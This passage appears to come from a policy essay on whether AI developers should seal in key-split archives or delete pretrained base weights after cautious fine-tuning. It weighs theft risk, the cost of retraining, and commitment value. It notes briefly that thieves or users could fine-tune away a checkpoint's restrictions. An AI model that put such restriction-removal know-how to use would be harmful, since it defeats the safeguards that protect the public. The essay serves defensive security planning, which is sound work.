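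Sealing the base keeps the most important option with far less exposure. The developer encrypts one or two copies, stores them offline and divides the key so that, for example, any three of five people can unlock them together. If each keyholder has a 2% chance each year of being bribed or coerced, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker gets three or more is about 0.008%. The developer can also accidentally lose two parts of the key and still open the archive. The 0.008% estimate would be far too low if all five keyholders reported to the same executive, who could instruct them to unlock it. To reduce that risk, one or more parts could go to a board member or an outside body.

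If the developer seals only the base model, it would lose the intermediate checkpoints and have to repeat the fine-tuning. If it can protect one more set of weights, an SFT checkpoint without the cautious training is the obvious choice, because restarts from SFT checkpoints have the best experimental support. Before sealing anything, the developer should also record how often the base and SFT checkpoint use each of a range of strategies, so it can make some comparisons later without opening the archive.

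Deleting the pretrained base prevents anyone from stealing it, but the security benefit depends on what the developer keeps. If pretraining costs 100 units and there is a 10% chance that the developer will later have to replace the base, deleting it costs 10 units on average. If the chance of theft is 5%, deletion is worthwhile only when a theft that includes the base would do at least 200 units more harm than a theft of the conservative checkpoint alone. For a model that could help people build weapons, the total harm could be much greater than that. But if a thief can easily remove the conservative checkpoint's restrictions, deleting the base would prevent little of it. The developer's own losses are also a poor guide to whether deletion is worthwhile, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

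Another argument for deletion is that a company able to lift a restriction easily will face pressure to do so whenever a competitor moves ahead, and may persuade itself that its oversight has improved enough. Written policies can allow this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. A company can also rewrite its policy, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a new policy would not restore deleted weights.

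Deletion is a weaker commitment than it looks, however. The developer still has the conservative checkpoint, and further training may loosen its restrictions. It also has the data and code to pretrain again, and probably planned to train a new base within a year or two. Outsiders would struggle to verify a deletion, since a single hidden copy would undo it. If the developer permanently stores transcripts of an unrestricted model's work for investigators, those transcripts could still serve as training examples for the strategies that the deletion was supposed to remove.

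Being able to return easily to the pretrained base may also make developers more likely to train cautiously. If cautious training meant giving up capabilities for good, teams would resist it or apply it only to strategies already known to be dangerous. A developer that can return to the base loses only time and some compute, so it can reasonably restrict anything its reviewers cannot judge. The coding agent's developer was in this position when it discouraged the compact routine without knowing whether it was sound.

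A sealed archive with release conditions written in advance could preserve some of the commitment. For instance, when the developer first seals the weights, it could publish a rule that the keyholders may release the base only after the new review tools detect a set proportion of planted faults in parallel code. A determined leadership could still change the rule, but other people would be able to see the change.

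### Base models that are already public

Deleting a base model has almost no effect once its developer has released it for anyone to download. Copies of DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, are on computers that DeepSeek does not control. If DeepSeek deleted its own copy, it would lose convenient access to the model, but other people could still use theirs.

A developer that builds on someone else's open model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, adds little security risk by keeping the starting weights. It should still save its own copy, because the original host could withdraw or replace the files. It should focus its security effort on what it has added, such as the trained agent, the environments and any version with refusals removed. The public weights may not be a pretrained base. If the model's makers released only a fine-tuned version, a developer that restarts from it inherits their choices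 about what to discourage, which it may know little about.

The argument for deleting the pretrained base as a commitment is also much weaker when its weights are public. The coding agent's developer could promise never to go back to an open base, but a competitor could download the same base and train it without the restriction. The promise would still apply to the developer's own products.

The decision to release the weights is the one that matters for security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a weight release as a significant change that can call for a new assessment, and says that tests should then account for attackers who fine-tune the model. A developer who releases only the conservative checkpoint should likewise test it on the assumption that users will train the caution away. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data protects public models for longer, but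 a developer who has already released a base model can filter only the data for the next one.
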